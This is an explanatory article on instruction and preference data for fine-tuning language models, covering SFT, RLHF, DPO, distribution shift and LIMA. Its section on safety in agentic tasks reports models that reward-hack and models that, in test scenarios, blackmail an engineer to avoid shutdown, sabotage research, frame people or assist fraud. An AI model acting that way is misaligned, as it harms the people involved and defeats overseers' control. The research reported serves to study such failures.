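# Instruction and preference data for fine-tuning language models: where it comes from and what it has to match

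## What are instruction data and preference data, and what do they have to match?

Developers use instruction data and preference data to turn a language model into an assistant. An item of instruction data pairs a prompt (the input that a user or a data writer gives the model) with an answer for the model to imitate. An item of preference data pairs a prompt with two or more answers and a judgement of which is better. Both collections are tiny compared with the web pages, books and code from which the model first learned language, but they shape much of how the assistant behaves. Paid workers write some items and chatbot users supply others, but other language models now generate most of the answers.

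### From base model to assistant

Developers start from a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large text collection. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to reply to it. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, illustrates this with the prompt "What is the capital of France?". A base model might continue with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, because that extends the pattern, even though it may well have learned that Paris is the capital.

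In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out a three-step sequence that later recipes have adapted. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained the base model to reproduce answers that hired workers, known as labelers, had written.
2. Labelers then ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on those rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score.
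3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the fine-tuned model generated new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

Recent recipes are longer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In the reinforcement learning stage, a program checks many of the answers, for instance by running code against tests. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes eight stages, starting with SFT and ending with RLHF. The team puts RLHF last because a model can more easily exploit flaws in a judgement of open-ended quality than in a check of a mathematical result.

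### An instruction example and its loss

Developers usually store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. In an example from Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the manual for a widely used training library, the first message has the role "user" and the content "What color is the sky?". The second has the role "assistant" and the content "It is blue."

Software flattens this list into a single sequence before passing it to the model, using a chat template, a set of fixed markers that separate the user's text from the model's own. A typical template puts a marker before each message to show whether the turn is the user's or the assistant's, and another after it to close the turn. When somebody uses the finished model, the software ends the input just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model generates tokens until it produces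 a closing marker.

Two models built on the same base model can have different templates. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose template puts an instruction marker on either side of each user message, with Zephyr-7B, whose template names the speaker before each turn. The guide warns that such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue writing the user's message.

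Training lowers a number called the loss. For SFT it is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

SFT loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt with its markers, yₜ is the t-th of the answer's T tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given everything before it. Suppose "It is blue." splits into four tokens (ignoring the closing marker) and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. The loss is about 0.48. If training raises the probability of "blue" from 0.4 to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.31. For a whole dataset, *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, divides by the total number of answer tokens, not the number of examples, so long answers carry more weight than short ones.

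The prompt's tokens appear in this formula only as context. Developers "mask" them so that the model isn't trained to produce them. In a conversation of several turns, developers can count every assistant answer in the loss or only the final one. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the library masks the prompt by default when a record keeps prompt and answer in separate fields, but a plain list of messages needs an extra setting to restrict the loss to the assistant's text. After masking, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens in the Rufus-Air instruction data count in the loss.

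### A preference example and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference record gives the model an answer to avoid as well as the answer to copy that an SFT example provides. In Hugging Face's example, the prompt is again "What color is the sky?", the chosen answer is "It is blue." and the rejected answer is "It is green." The software puts each answer into the chat template after the same prompt.

Real pairs are seldom so clear-cut. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert shows two answers to a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and the wavelengths that scatter more. The other is vague and ends by calling it basically just physics, but neither is false. The chosen answer in a preference record only has to be better than its alternative, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, and a model can learn from a pair in which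 both answers are wrong. Lambert justifies collecting such data on the grounds that it is far easier for people and models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

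If r(A) = 2.0 and r(B) = 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the model predicts that a judge will prefer A about 82% of the time. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result. To train a reward model, developers minimize −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In this example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose A and 1.70 if the labeler chose B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores strongly towards each other.

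The assumption simplifies people's preferences. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences have many dimensions, depend on context and framing, and can be intransitive, meaning somebody may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of single scores can reproduce these preferences. Labelers often also record how strongly they prefer an answer, but reward-model training commonly uses only which of the two answers they preferred.

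RLHF then uses the scores. For each prompt x the model generates an answer y, and training raises the average value of

r(x, y) − β × log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)].

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from p₀, a frozen copy taken after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model can find odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. This step needs stored prompts but no stored answers, because the model generates its own during training.

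DPO skips the reward model. Its loss, as Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, restate it, is for a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B

DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × log[p(A | x) / p₀(A | x)] − β × log[p(B | x) / p₀(B | x)]).

This is the same Bradley-Terry loss, but an answer's score is now β times the log of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began. At the start, every ratio is 1 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a 50/50 guess. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B lowers the loss only to 0.63, so training still pushes the two probabilities further apart. In its basic form, DPO generates no answers during training, so the model can learn only from those already in the dataset, whether people or models wrote them.

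### Four things to match

Kim and colleagues describe a preference dataset as the product of three distributions. In words, the probability of finding a given record is

P(prompt) × P(answers | prompt) × P(judgement | prompt, answers).

To create preference data, a person or program supplies a prompt, one or more models or people answer it, and a judge compares the answers. Instruction data include only prompts and answers, with one answer per prompt. The prompts, answers and judgments in the data each have a counterpart in the world, and a difference between what a model trains on and what it meets in use is called a distribution shift.

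The prompts should resemble actual use in their distribution, which is how often each kind of prompt occurs. A dataset full of school algebra is a poor match for a service whose users paste in contracts and ask for summaries. Lambert recommends prompts whose distribution is similar to that of the tasks the developer cares about.

The format should match the deployed interface. The template's markers are technically part of the prompt, but the format can be wrong even when the content is right. For example, a forum page may contain exactly the question a user would ask and a good reply, but lack marked turns, a system message (the developer's background instructions) and the layout that chat users expect.

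The answers may need to resemble those of the model being trained. On-policy answers come from that model or a recent version of it, and off-policy answers come from elsewhere. Lambert uses "on-policy" loosely for preference data, to cover the current family of models. He considers the match important for preference data but largely irrelevant for instruction data, which developers apply directly to a base model. The match matters for a reward model because its scores are best grounded for the kinds of answer that judges compared, and RLHF uses it to score whatever the model being trained now writes.

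The judgements should reflect the people whose preferences count, but here the target is much less obvious. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers. Most of the prompts came from other people, so the labelers also had to guess what those people wanted. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is one reason to treat a judgement as a probability.

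Kim and colleagues argue that judgements are the troublesome factor. They reason that developers control where prompts and answers come from and can reduce the uncertainty by collecting more of them, while human inconsistency and the errors of automated judges persist however much data there is. This is reasonable for random noise, but it does not cover prompts or answers that differ systematically from what the model will be used for. If the model will be used on contracts and the pool contains only algebra problems, collecting ten times as many algebra problems will not fill the gap.

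One of the three factors can also determine another. For the preference data of Olmo 3's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues took each chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and each rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion. They assumed that the larger model's answer was better, without comparing the two, so their choice of answers also determined the judgement.

### How much data each step uses

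InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for RLHF. Base models learn from trillions of tokens. The first and largest stage of Olmo 3's training used up to 5.9 trillion.

Open instruction datasets have since grown to millions of examples. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.27 million examples for SFT, 200,000 prompts for DPO and roughly 100,000 for reinforcement learning. For the version that answers without a reasoning trace, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 2,152,112 instruction examples and 259,922 preference pairs, compared with 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback, an older, widely used preference dataset. Rufus-Air has 9.01 million instruction examples, all from public datasets, with no new human annotation.

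Counts of examples can mislead. About 753,000 of the Olmo 3 reasoning examples come from only about 47,000 distinct mathematics problems, each repeated 16 times with different answers. In Rufus-Air, mathematics and coding-agent examples (records of a model working through a programming task with tools) make up 19% of the examples but 49% of the tokens in the loss, because their answers are so long. Longer examples also account for much of the recent growth in the amount of data. Lambert puts the instruction data of Tülu 3, an earlier recipe from the Allen Institute, at about 300 million tokens and the reasoning data of Olmo 3, a year later, at about 20 billion. That is still only about one three-hundredth of what the Olmo 3 base model was trained on.

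### Win rates and model judges

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so researchers mostly compare them. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to that of a fixed baseline. A win rate of 50% means the two models are level, and 60% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Ouyang and colleagues used labelers as judges and chose as their baseline an SFT model that performed near the middle of the models they tested. With a much weaker or stronger baseline, the win rates would have bunched near 100% or 0%.

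Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. Kim and colleagues list several ways to get a graded preference from a judge. A developer can ask it the same question repeatedly and average the choices, ask it for a number, or read the probabilities it gives to the tokens for each option. Developers use judges to label preference data and to test the finished model. Two such tests are AlpacaEval 2, which Ettinger and colleagues report, and Arena-Hard v2, which Chang and colleagues report. Both score chat models by win rate.

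A win rate holds for one baseline, one set of prompts and one judge, so figures from different tests are not comparable. With 500 prompts, chance alone gives a result near 50% a margin of error of more than four percentage points either way. Lambert lists length, formatting habits and the opening words of an answer among the things that sway preference judgements, and Ettinger and colleagues report results on a version of AlpacaEval 2 that corrects for length. Results are hardest to interpret when similar model judges labeled the training pairs and graded the outcome. A higher win rate may then mean only that the model's answers better fit what those judges score highly, and checking this requires a different judge, preferably a human.

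## How much is lost when training prompts differ from the prompts a model meets?

A model trained on prompts that differ from the ones users send can perform much worse than a model trained on matching prompts, or almost as well. The size of the gap depends mostly on transfer, meaning how much training on one kind of prompt improves the answers to another.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 training examples, and users send two kinds of prompt: classification ("Is this review positive or negative?") and open-ended writing. Suppose also that the error rate on each kind is 40% divided by the square root of the number of training examples of that kind, in thousands. With 1,000 examples of one kind, the model fails on 40% of prompts of that kind, and with 4,000 it fails on 20%.

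Classification examples are easy to find, so the developer collects 9,000 of them and 1,000 writing examples. The error rates are then 13.3% on classification and 40% on writing. On a test set with the same 90/10 mix, the average error is 0.9 × 13.3% + 0.1 × 40% = 16%, which looks acceptable. But if 80% of users' prompts ask for writing, the same model's average error in use is 0.2 × 13.3% + 0.8 × 40% = 34.7%, because writing has more weight in the average.

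If the developer had matched the prompts in use by collecting 2,000 classification and 8,000 writing examples, the average error in use would have been 17.0%, so the mismatch adds nearly 18 percentage points. A split of about 2,840 to 7,160 gives a slightly lower error, 16.7%. The first examples of any kind help the most, so rare kinds should get a little more than their share.

All this assumes no transfer. Suppose instead that each example of one kind is worth half an example of the other.

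| Training examples (classification / writing) | Average error in use, no transfer | Average error in use, half transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 / 1,000 | 34.7% | 16.2% |
| 2,000 / 8,000 | 17.0% | 13.9% |

The loss from the same mismatch falls to 2.3 points. A developer can't determine which column applies by comparing the two mixes of prompts, and needs to train on both mixes and test on actual use.

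### Academic tasks and customers' prompts in 2022

In an early experiment of this kind, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model separately on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language-processing tasks with added instructions. They compared these models with InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN model's 78% of the time and to the T0 model's 79% of the time, with a margin of error of four points.

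One explanation is the mix of tasks. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Academic collections are weighted toward classification and question answering because researchers can score those answers automatically, which is hard to do for a short story. Ouyang and colleagues also suspected that academic datasets lack variety in the inputs that interest real users.

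The 78% figure combines two differences, however, since InstructGPT had also gone through RLHF. The team's SFT-only baseline helps to separate them. It learned from only about 13,000 prompts, whereas the FLAN and T0 models each learned from about 900,000 examples. Yet the FLAN model won only 29.8% of its comparisons with this baseline, and the T0 model 26.8%. InstructGPT won 73.4%. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the FLAN model sits about 0.9 below the baseline and InstructGPT about 1.0 above it, so the choice of instruction data mattered about as much as adding RLHF. This division is only rough, since adding the two gaps implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but labelers preferred it 78% of the time.

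More academic data would probably not have closed the gap, because the FLAN model's reward score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. Even the SFT comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. The answers in many academic datasets are labels or short phrases, while labelers wrote the baseline's answers in full. The same team of labelers also judged the outputs. The prompts alone probably had a smaller effect than these win rates suggest.

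Fitting a model to customers' prompts also lowered its scores on some academic tests. On SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension, GPT-3 scored 64.3 without worked examples in the prompt. The SFT model scored 57.7, and a version trained with plain RLHF scored 43.7. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF raised the score to 59.9 but barely helped on DROP, a test of reasoning over passages. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that the broadest instruction-following model would train on both customers' prompts and academic datasets. They also found that InstructGPT could sometimes follow instructions in other languages, even though over 96% of their data was in English.

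### Shifts over time, between users and between regions

Academic exercises are an obvious mismatch for customers who want stories and advertising copy. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, looked for subtler shifts among the users of a single service. Their data came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models, from which they took 479,000 English-language opening prompts and the answers to them. They divided these pairs in three ways:

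- by time, into 12 consecutive blocks of equal size, which they call months
- by user group, according to when a user first appeared and how many prompts the user sent per day, which gave eight usable groups
- by region, using nine places such as California, Paris and Tokyo

The LENS method compares two models in each setting. One learns from shifted prompts, for example those of early users who wrote little. The other, called the oracle, learns from prompts in the same category as the test prompts, for example those of late users who wrote a lot. Both start from the same base model and imitate the same number of stored answers (10,000, or 5,000 for regions). GPT-4o then compares their answers to 100 test prompts. The 192 settings include 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for regions. Training three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 shifted training sets produced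 81 shifted models.

Seegmiller and Preum also measured how far the training prompts were from the test prompts, mainly with MAUVE, a score other researchers had designed to compare machine-written text with human text. The calculation turns 1,000 prompts from each set into vectors, groups similar vectors into clusters, and counts how often each set falls into each cluster, which gives two lists of frequencies, P and Q. It then measures how far P and Q diverge from each blend λP + (1 − λ)Q as λ runs from 0 to 1. The divergences trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. Scores range from near 0, when the two sets hardly overlap, to near 1, when they are almost indistinguishable. Random samples of WildChat scored 0.96 against each other.

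| Type of shift | Average MAUVE | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(Seegmiller and Preum also give the user-group figure as 88%, but their averaged results put it at 87.2%.)

These are loss rates in head-to-head comparisons. The paper's abstract describes them as "large performance drops (73% average loss)", which readers could mistake for a 73% fall in accuracy. A judge may prefer the oracle's answer nine times out of ten even if it is only slightly better each time. The 44% loss rate for time is also milder than it sounds, because a model at no disadvantage would lose as often as it won. The seven-point difference between losses and wins is the evidence of a disadvantage. The loss rate tended to rise as the gap between the training months and the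 test month grew.

### Why user groups show twice the loss rate of time periods

By MAUVE, user groups differ from each other less than time periods do, yet the shifted models lost twice as often when the shift was between user groups. User groups are also the mildest shift by a measure of overlapping words and phrases, which gives 0.49 for user groups, 0.24 for time periods and 0.57 for random samples.

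Part of the answer is how Seegmiller and Preum built the oracles. For a test on month 7, the oracle's training data come from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its examples date from the test month. A shifted model for the same test might use months 0 to 3, which also supply about half of the oracle's data, so the two models are trained on many of the same prompts. For user groups, the oracle's data come only from the test group, and none of the shifted model's data do. MAUVE doesn't capture this difference in overlap because it compares the shifted training prompts with the test prompts, not with the oracle's training prompts.

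Repeated prompts probably add to the oracle's advantage. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but heavy users often reuse one template with a new message pasted in, and one such template appeared several times in a small manual sample. The researchers drew training and test prompts from the same user group without separating individual users, so an oracle may have been trained on near copies of its test prompts. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a customer's prompts in either the training set or the test set.

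Templates can't be the whole explanation, since users who wrote little showed much less of this pattern. Loss rates also vary little between groups, though they should vary a good deal if templates drove the result. Their standard deviation is two to four points, depending on the base model, and chance alone would produce about three with 100 test prompts.

Other explanations for the gap between user groups and time periods are weaker. Their training sets were the same size. Language can matter for regions, where at least one French prompt from Paris passed the English filter, but it is a less likely cause of this gap. Better stored answers in some groups can't explain it either. The 56 settings cover every pairing of the eight groups in both directions, so a model trained on better answers should have won often on other groups' prompts, but the shifted models won 2% of the time.

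That figure is surprising for two models that share a base model and imitate answers from the same company's systems. It is also odd that shifts between user groups (MAUVE 0.61) and between regions (0.05) led to almost the same loss rate, although one of the milder regional shifts, from Tokyo to California, gave a lower rate of 77%. A simple control would be to train two models on different random samples of WildChat and count how often each one loses. Seegmiller and Preum calculated MAUVE for 72 such pairs of samples but reported no loss rates for them. They also don't describe swapping the order in which the judge saw the answers. The experiment is good evidence that training on the right users' prompts helps, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

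### Matching prompts during RLHF

Developers can change prompts most easily in RLHF, because that step needs no stored answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether doing so helps. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter SFT model that solved 46% of the problems in GSM, a test of grade-school math. They ran RLHF on it with four reward models and three sets of 20,000 prompts: problems from GSM's own training set, math prompts from other datasets, and general prompts from UltraFeedback.

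The best combination, a reward model with 70 billion parameters and GSM's own training problems, raised the score by 16 points to 62%. Not all of that gain came from matching the prompts, since a reward model of the same size raised the score to 58% in a separate run with 60,000 general UltraFeedback prompts.

For a general assistant, changing the prompts didn't help. Ivison and colleagues replaced some of the UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, without changing the total number. The average over 11 tests fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with every reward model, and neither mathematics nor coding improved consistently. They suggest that UltraFeedback was already diverse enough. When they made the same change for a model built from Llama 3, the average dropped from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

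The reward model is a likely cause of such failures, because a prompt that suits the target task may be unlike those the reward model was trained on. The smaller reward model trained only on UltraFeedback led to worse GSM results with either set of mathematical prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that unfamiliar prompts made a reward model less accurate and that it was even more sensitive to unfamiliar answers.

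*RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that results fell significantly when the RLHF prompts came from a different collection than the reward model's training prompts, though starting the reward model from a different base model lowered them more. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so its RLHF prompts came from the reward model's own preference data. They also excluded mathematics and competitive programming, which later stages could check more reliably with programs. Including mathematics had lowered the score on AIME25, a set of competition problems, by 2%. In 2026, Chang and colleagues found that RLHF on unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, noticeably weakened their model's coding.

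Adding more prompts does not make up for choosing them poorly. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger set of prompts brought no improvement. The new prompts with the highest reward scores led to the most frequent and severe reward hacking, in which a model gains reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers therefore selected prompts on which the model still scored poorly.

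An improvement in mathematics after training on mathematics prompts doesn't prove that the reward model judged the answers well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) argues that even random rewards can reinforce correct answers if every prompt is mathematical and the base model is already likely to answer correctly. On a broad mix of prompts, random rewards would push the model towards random text.

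For developers, it therefore matters more that training prompts resemble those the reward model was trained on than that they resemble the target task. If the target task's prompts are unlike the reward model's, developers can train a reward model on the new kind of prompt or, where the task allows it, use a program that checks answers instead.

### Safety training in chat and behavior in agentic tasks

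Much safety training still consists of single exchanges, in which a user makes a request and the model answers or declines. But developers increasingly deploy the same models as agents, which take many steps to complete a task and use tools to read files, send messages and run code.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that good behavior learned on training prompts may not carry over to different prompts. They took a model that had become misaligned through reward hacking and trained it with standard RLHF on chat-like prompts. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) recount in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, the model then behaved well in chat tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks.

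Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young explain why such gaps are likely. A chat-style test might state in one paragraph that the model is about to be replaced and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would learn the same news from an email among many unrelated ones, and nobody would point out that it faced a moral choice. It would also act through a long series of small steps, each of which might look harmless. Software around the model supplies memory and prompts it to plan, and earlier steps affect later ones. Training that compares two short answers to one short prompt covers little of this. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that the evidence is preliminary and that the usual size of the gap is unknown. They also doubt that training inside one agent system would be enough, because customers connect models to many others.

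*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases in which a model wrote a refusal and made a prohibited tool call in the same response. A reward model that scores only the text would give the refusal a high score.

The most detailed follow-up is *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. In fictional test scenarios, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes taken seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The vast majority of their safety data had been ordinary chat without tools, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat. The team largely rejected the possibility that other parts of training had encouraged the behavior, because alignment improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had received none of the new remedies.

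They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime).

| Added training data | Approximate size | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
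| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Chats in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice chats in the last row did as well as 28 times as much data resembling the test, even though in them the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it, without using tools or acting. The quality of the answers seems to have made the difference. The team had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's constitution, a document that describes the character and values Claude should have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

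Training on prompts that closely match a test can also hide a problem without fixing it. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like scenarios, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

The form of the prompts still mattered somewhat. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system messages to chat-based reinforcement learning tasks. The user's request stayed the same and didn't require the tools, yet behavior in the agentic tests improved faster, by a small but significant amount. The experiments mainly used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the team warns that a score of zero on its tests doesn't guarantee safety elsewhere.

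There may be a deeper reason why safe behavior transfers poorly. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, treat an agent as a function f that turns a description of a task into a way of acting. The function's Lipschitz constant is the largest value of

(distance between f(task 1) and f(task 2)) / (distance between task 1 and task 2).

With a constant of 2, a change of 0.1 in the task can change the right behavior by at most 0.2. With a constant of 20, it can change it by up to 2, so examples from nearby tasks are much less useful for working out what to do. For a standard problem in control theory, they proved that the constant is in many cases higher when the controller must also withstand the worst possible disturbances, and that there is no limit to how many times higher it can be. Their experiments with a simulated quadcopter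 and with a language model handling customer records fit this result. The learners imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but were considerably worse at imitating the safe teachers on new tasks.

Slutzky and colleagues infer that more training on a subset of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. Training on reasons may do this, since a principle can stay the same when the right action changes. This is only a possible reading of the Anthropic results, which come from experiments that weren't designed to test the theory.

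Other researchers add safety examples to agentic training. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate a computer, describes an earlier method, AgentAlign. It combines refusals of harmful requests with complete multi-step solutions to harmless ones, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever it has tools. Another method trains agents in isolated test environments to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user before any sensitive action. Most of this work concerns agents with a fixed list of well-defined tools, which is a more structured setting than controlling a computer through its screen.

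Safety training for agents can survive later training stages. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers used DPO to train agents for safety and then for helpfulness. The agents kept 84% of the safety gain, although the researchers had expected the second step to undo most of it. But a gap between chat and agentic behavior remains. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe four further failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

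## How much of the match is a matter of format and style?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and inferred from it that a small set of examples should be enough for fine-tuning. Later experiments support this for style and for the basic habit of answering, but not for accuracy on hard tasks.

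### LIMA's 1,000 examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens, without RLHF. They wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to read as if the same helpful assistant had written them all.

| Source | Examples | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | High-scoring questions with their top answers, filtered automatically |
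| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | The same |
| wikiHow | 200 | Title as prompt, article as answer |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | Picked by hand from the most upvoted posts |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of academic tasks | 50 | One example from each of 50 writing tasks, some lightly edited |
| The team itself | 200 | Prompts and answers written for the purpose |

Much of the selection was about style. The team kept a Stack Exchange answer only if it scored at least 10 and was between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long, and dropped answers that used the first person or referred to other answers. In wikiHow articles, they changed the opening "This article" to "The following answer". They chose Reddit posts by hand because witty or sarcastic comments there often get more votes than informative ones. Many of the answers they wrote themselves acknowledge the question first,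 because a consistent format had improved the model in early trials.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They preferred it to Alpaca 65B, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples, by 53% to 26%, and the rest were ties. LIMA also beat DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, by 44% to 35%. The best-known result is that LIMA equaled or beat GPT-4 in 43% of cases, but most of those were ties. LIMA won 18% of the comparisons and GPT-4 won 57%.

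The test prompts also resembled the training data. Members of the team wrote 230 of them, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these writers had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts. Of 50 test prompts the team examined closely, 43 had a training example with a related format. LIMA failed on 6 of those 50 and on 4 of 20 prompts that had no related example, but these samples are too small to show whether the match mattered.

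### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples from different sources. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

| Training data | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered (varied prompts, good answers) | 3.83 |
| wikiHow (only "how to" prompts, good answers) | 3.49 |
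| Stack Exchange, unfiltered (varied prompts, mixed answers) | 3.33 |

Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data from 2,000 to 32,000 examples brought no improvement. The team concluded that varied prompts and good answers matter, and that quantity alone may not.

The experiment does not isolate these factors as cleanly as their labels suggest. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two websites differ in more than the variety of their prompts, and the wikiHow answers in LIMA are more than three times as long as those from Stack Exchange. The "quality" filter partly selects for length and tone. The grading instructions also reward layout. An answer that is clear, complete and insightful gets a 5 if it is poorly organized, and the description of a 6 mentions headings, bullet points and numbered lists. ChatGPT graded without an answer key, so the plateau shows only that extra examples did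 not improve the qualities it could detect from the text.

Fine-tuning data may not need careful curation to produce answers that a judge prefers. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Instruction Fine-Tuning* reports on a model trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as judge, this model beat one trained on LIMA's curated examples by 46.3% to 28.3%, and one trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples by 72.4% to 15.2%. Judges' preference for long answers could explain much of the second result, because the full-data model's answers averaged 86 tokens, compared with 225 for the model trained on the longest answers. It hardly explains the first, because the LIMA model's answers averaged 212.

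### Training on answers without prompts

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a style of answering, the training prompts may be unnecessary. An, Kim and Kim (2024) tested this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* with a method they call Response Tuning. They deleted the user's turn from every training example, leaving only the marker that opens the assistant's turn and the answer. The model could learn what answers look like, but not which answer belongs to which request.

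Llama-3.1-8B could still answer requests after being trained on LIMA's answers alone, without the prompts. Human raters judged 82% of its replies to 805 test prompts excellent, compared with 91% for the model trained with the prompts too. They found 95% of the untuned model's replies unacceptable. When raters compared the two trained models directly, they called 82% of the pairs a tie, preferred the model trained with prompts in 13%, and preferred the other in 5%. The replies they preferred from the model trained with prompts often had a format better suited to the request. Pairing prompts with answers therefore seems to help a model choose among the formats it has learned.

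Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, independently found the same and then removed still more of the usual fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles, and tested them on general requests. They also adjusted one base model's output with three hand-written rules, without changing its weights. A model judge compared each result with the same base model fine-tuned on LIMA in the normal way, with a correction for response length.

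| Adaptation | Llama-2-7B win rate | OLMo-7B win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without prompts | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 1,000 grade-school math problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 374 short Python tasks | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three rules | 24.4% | – |

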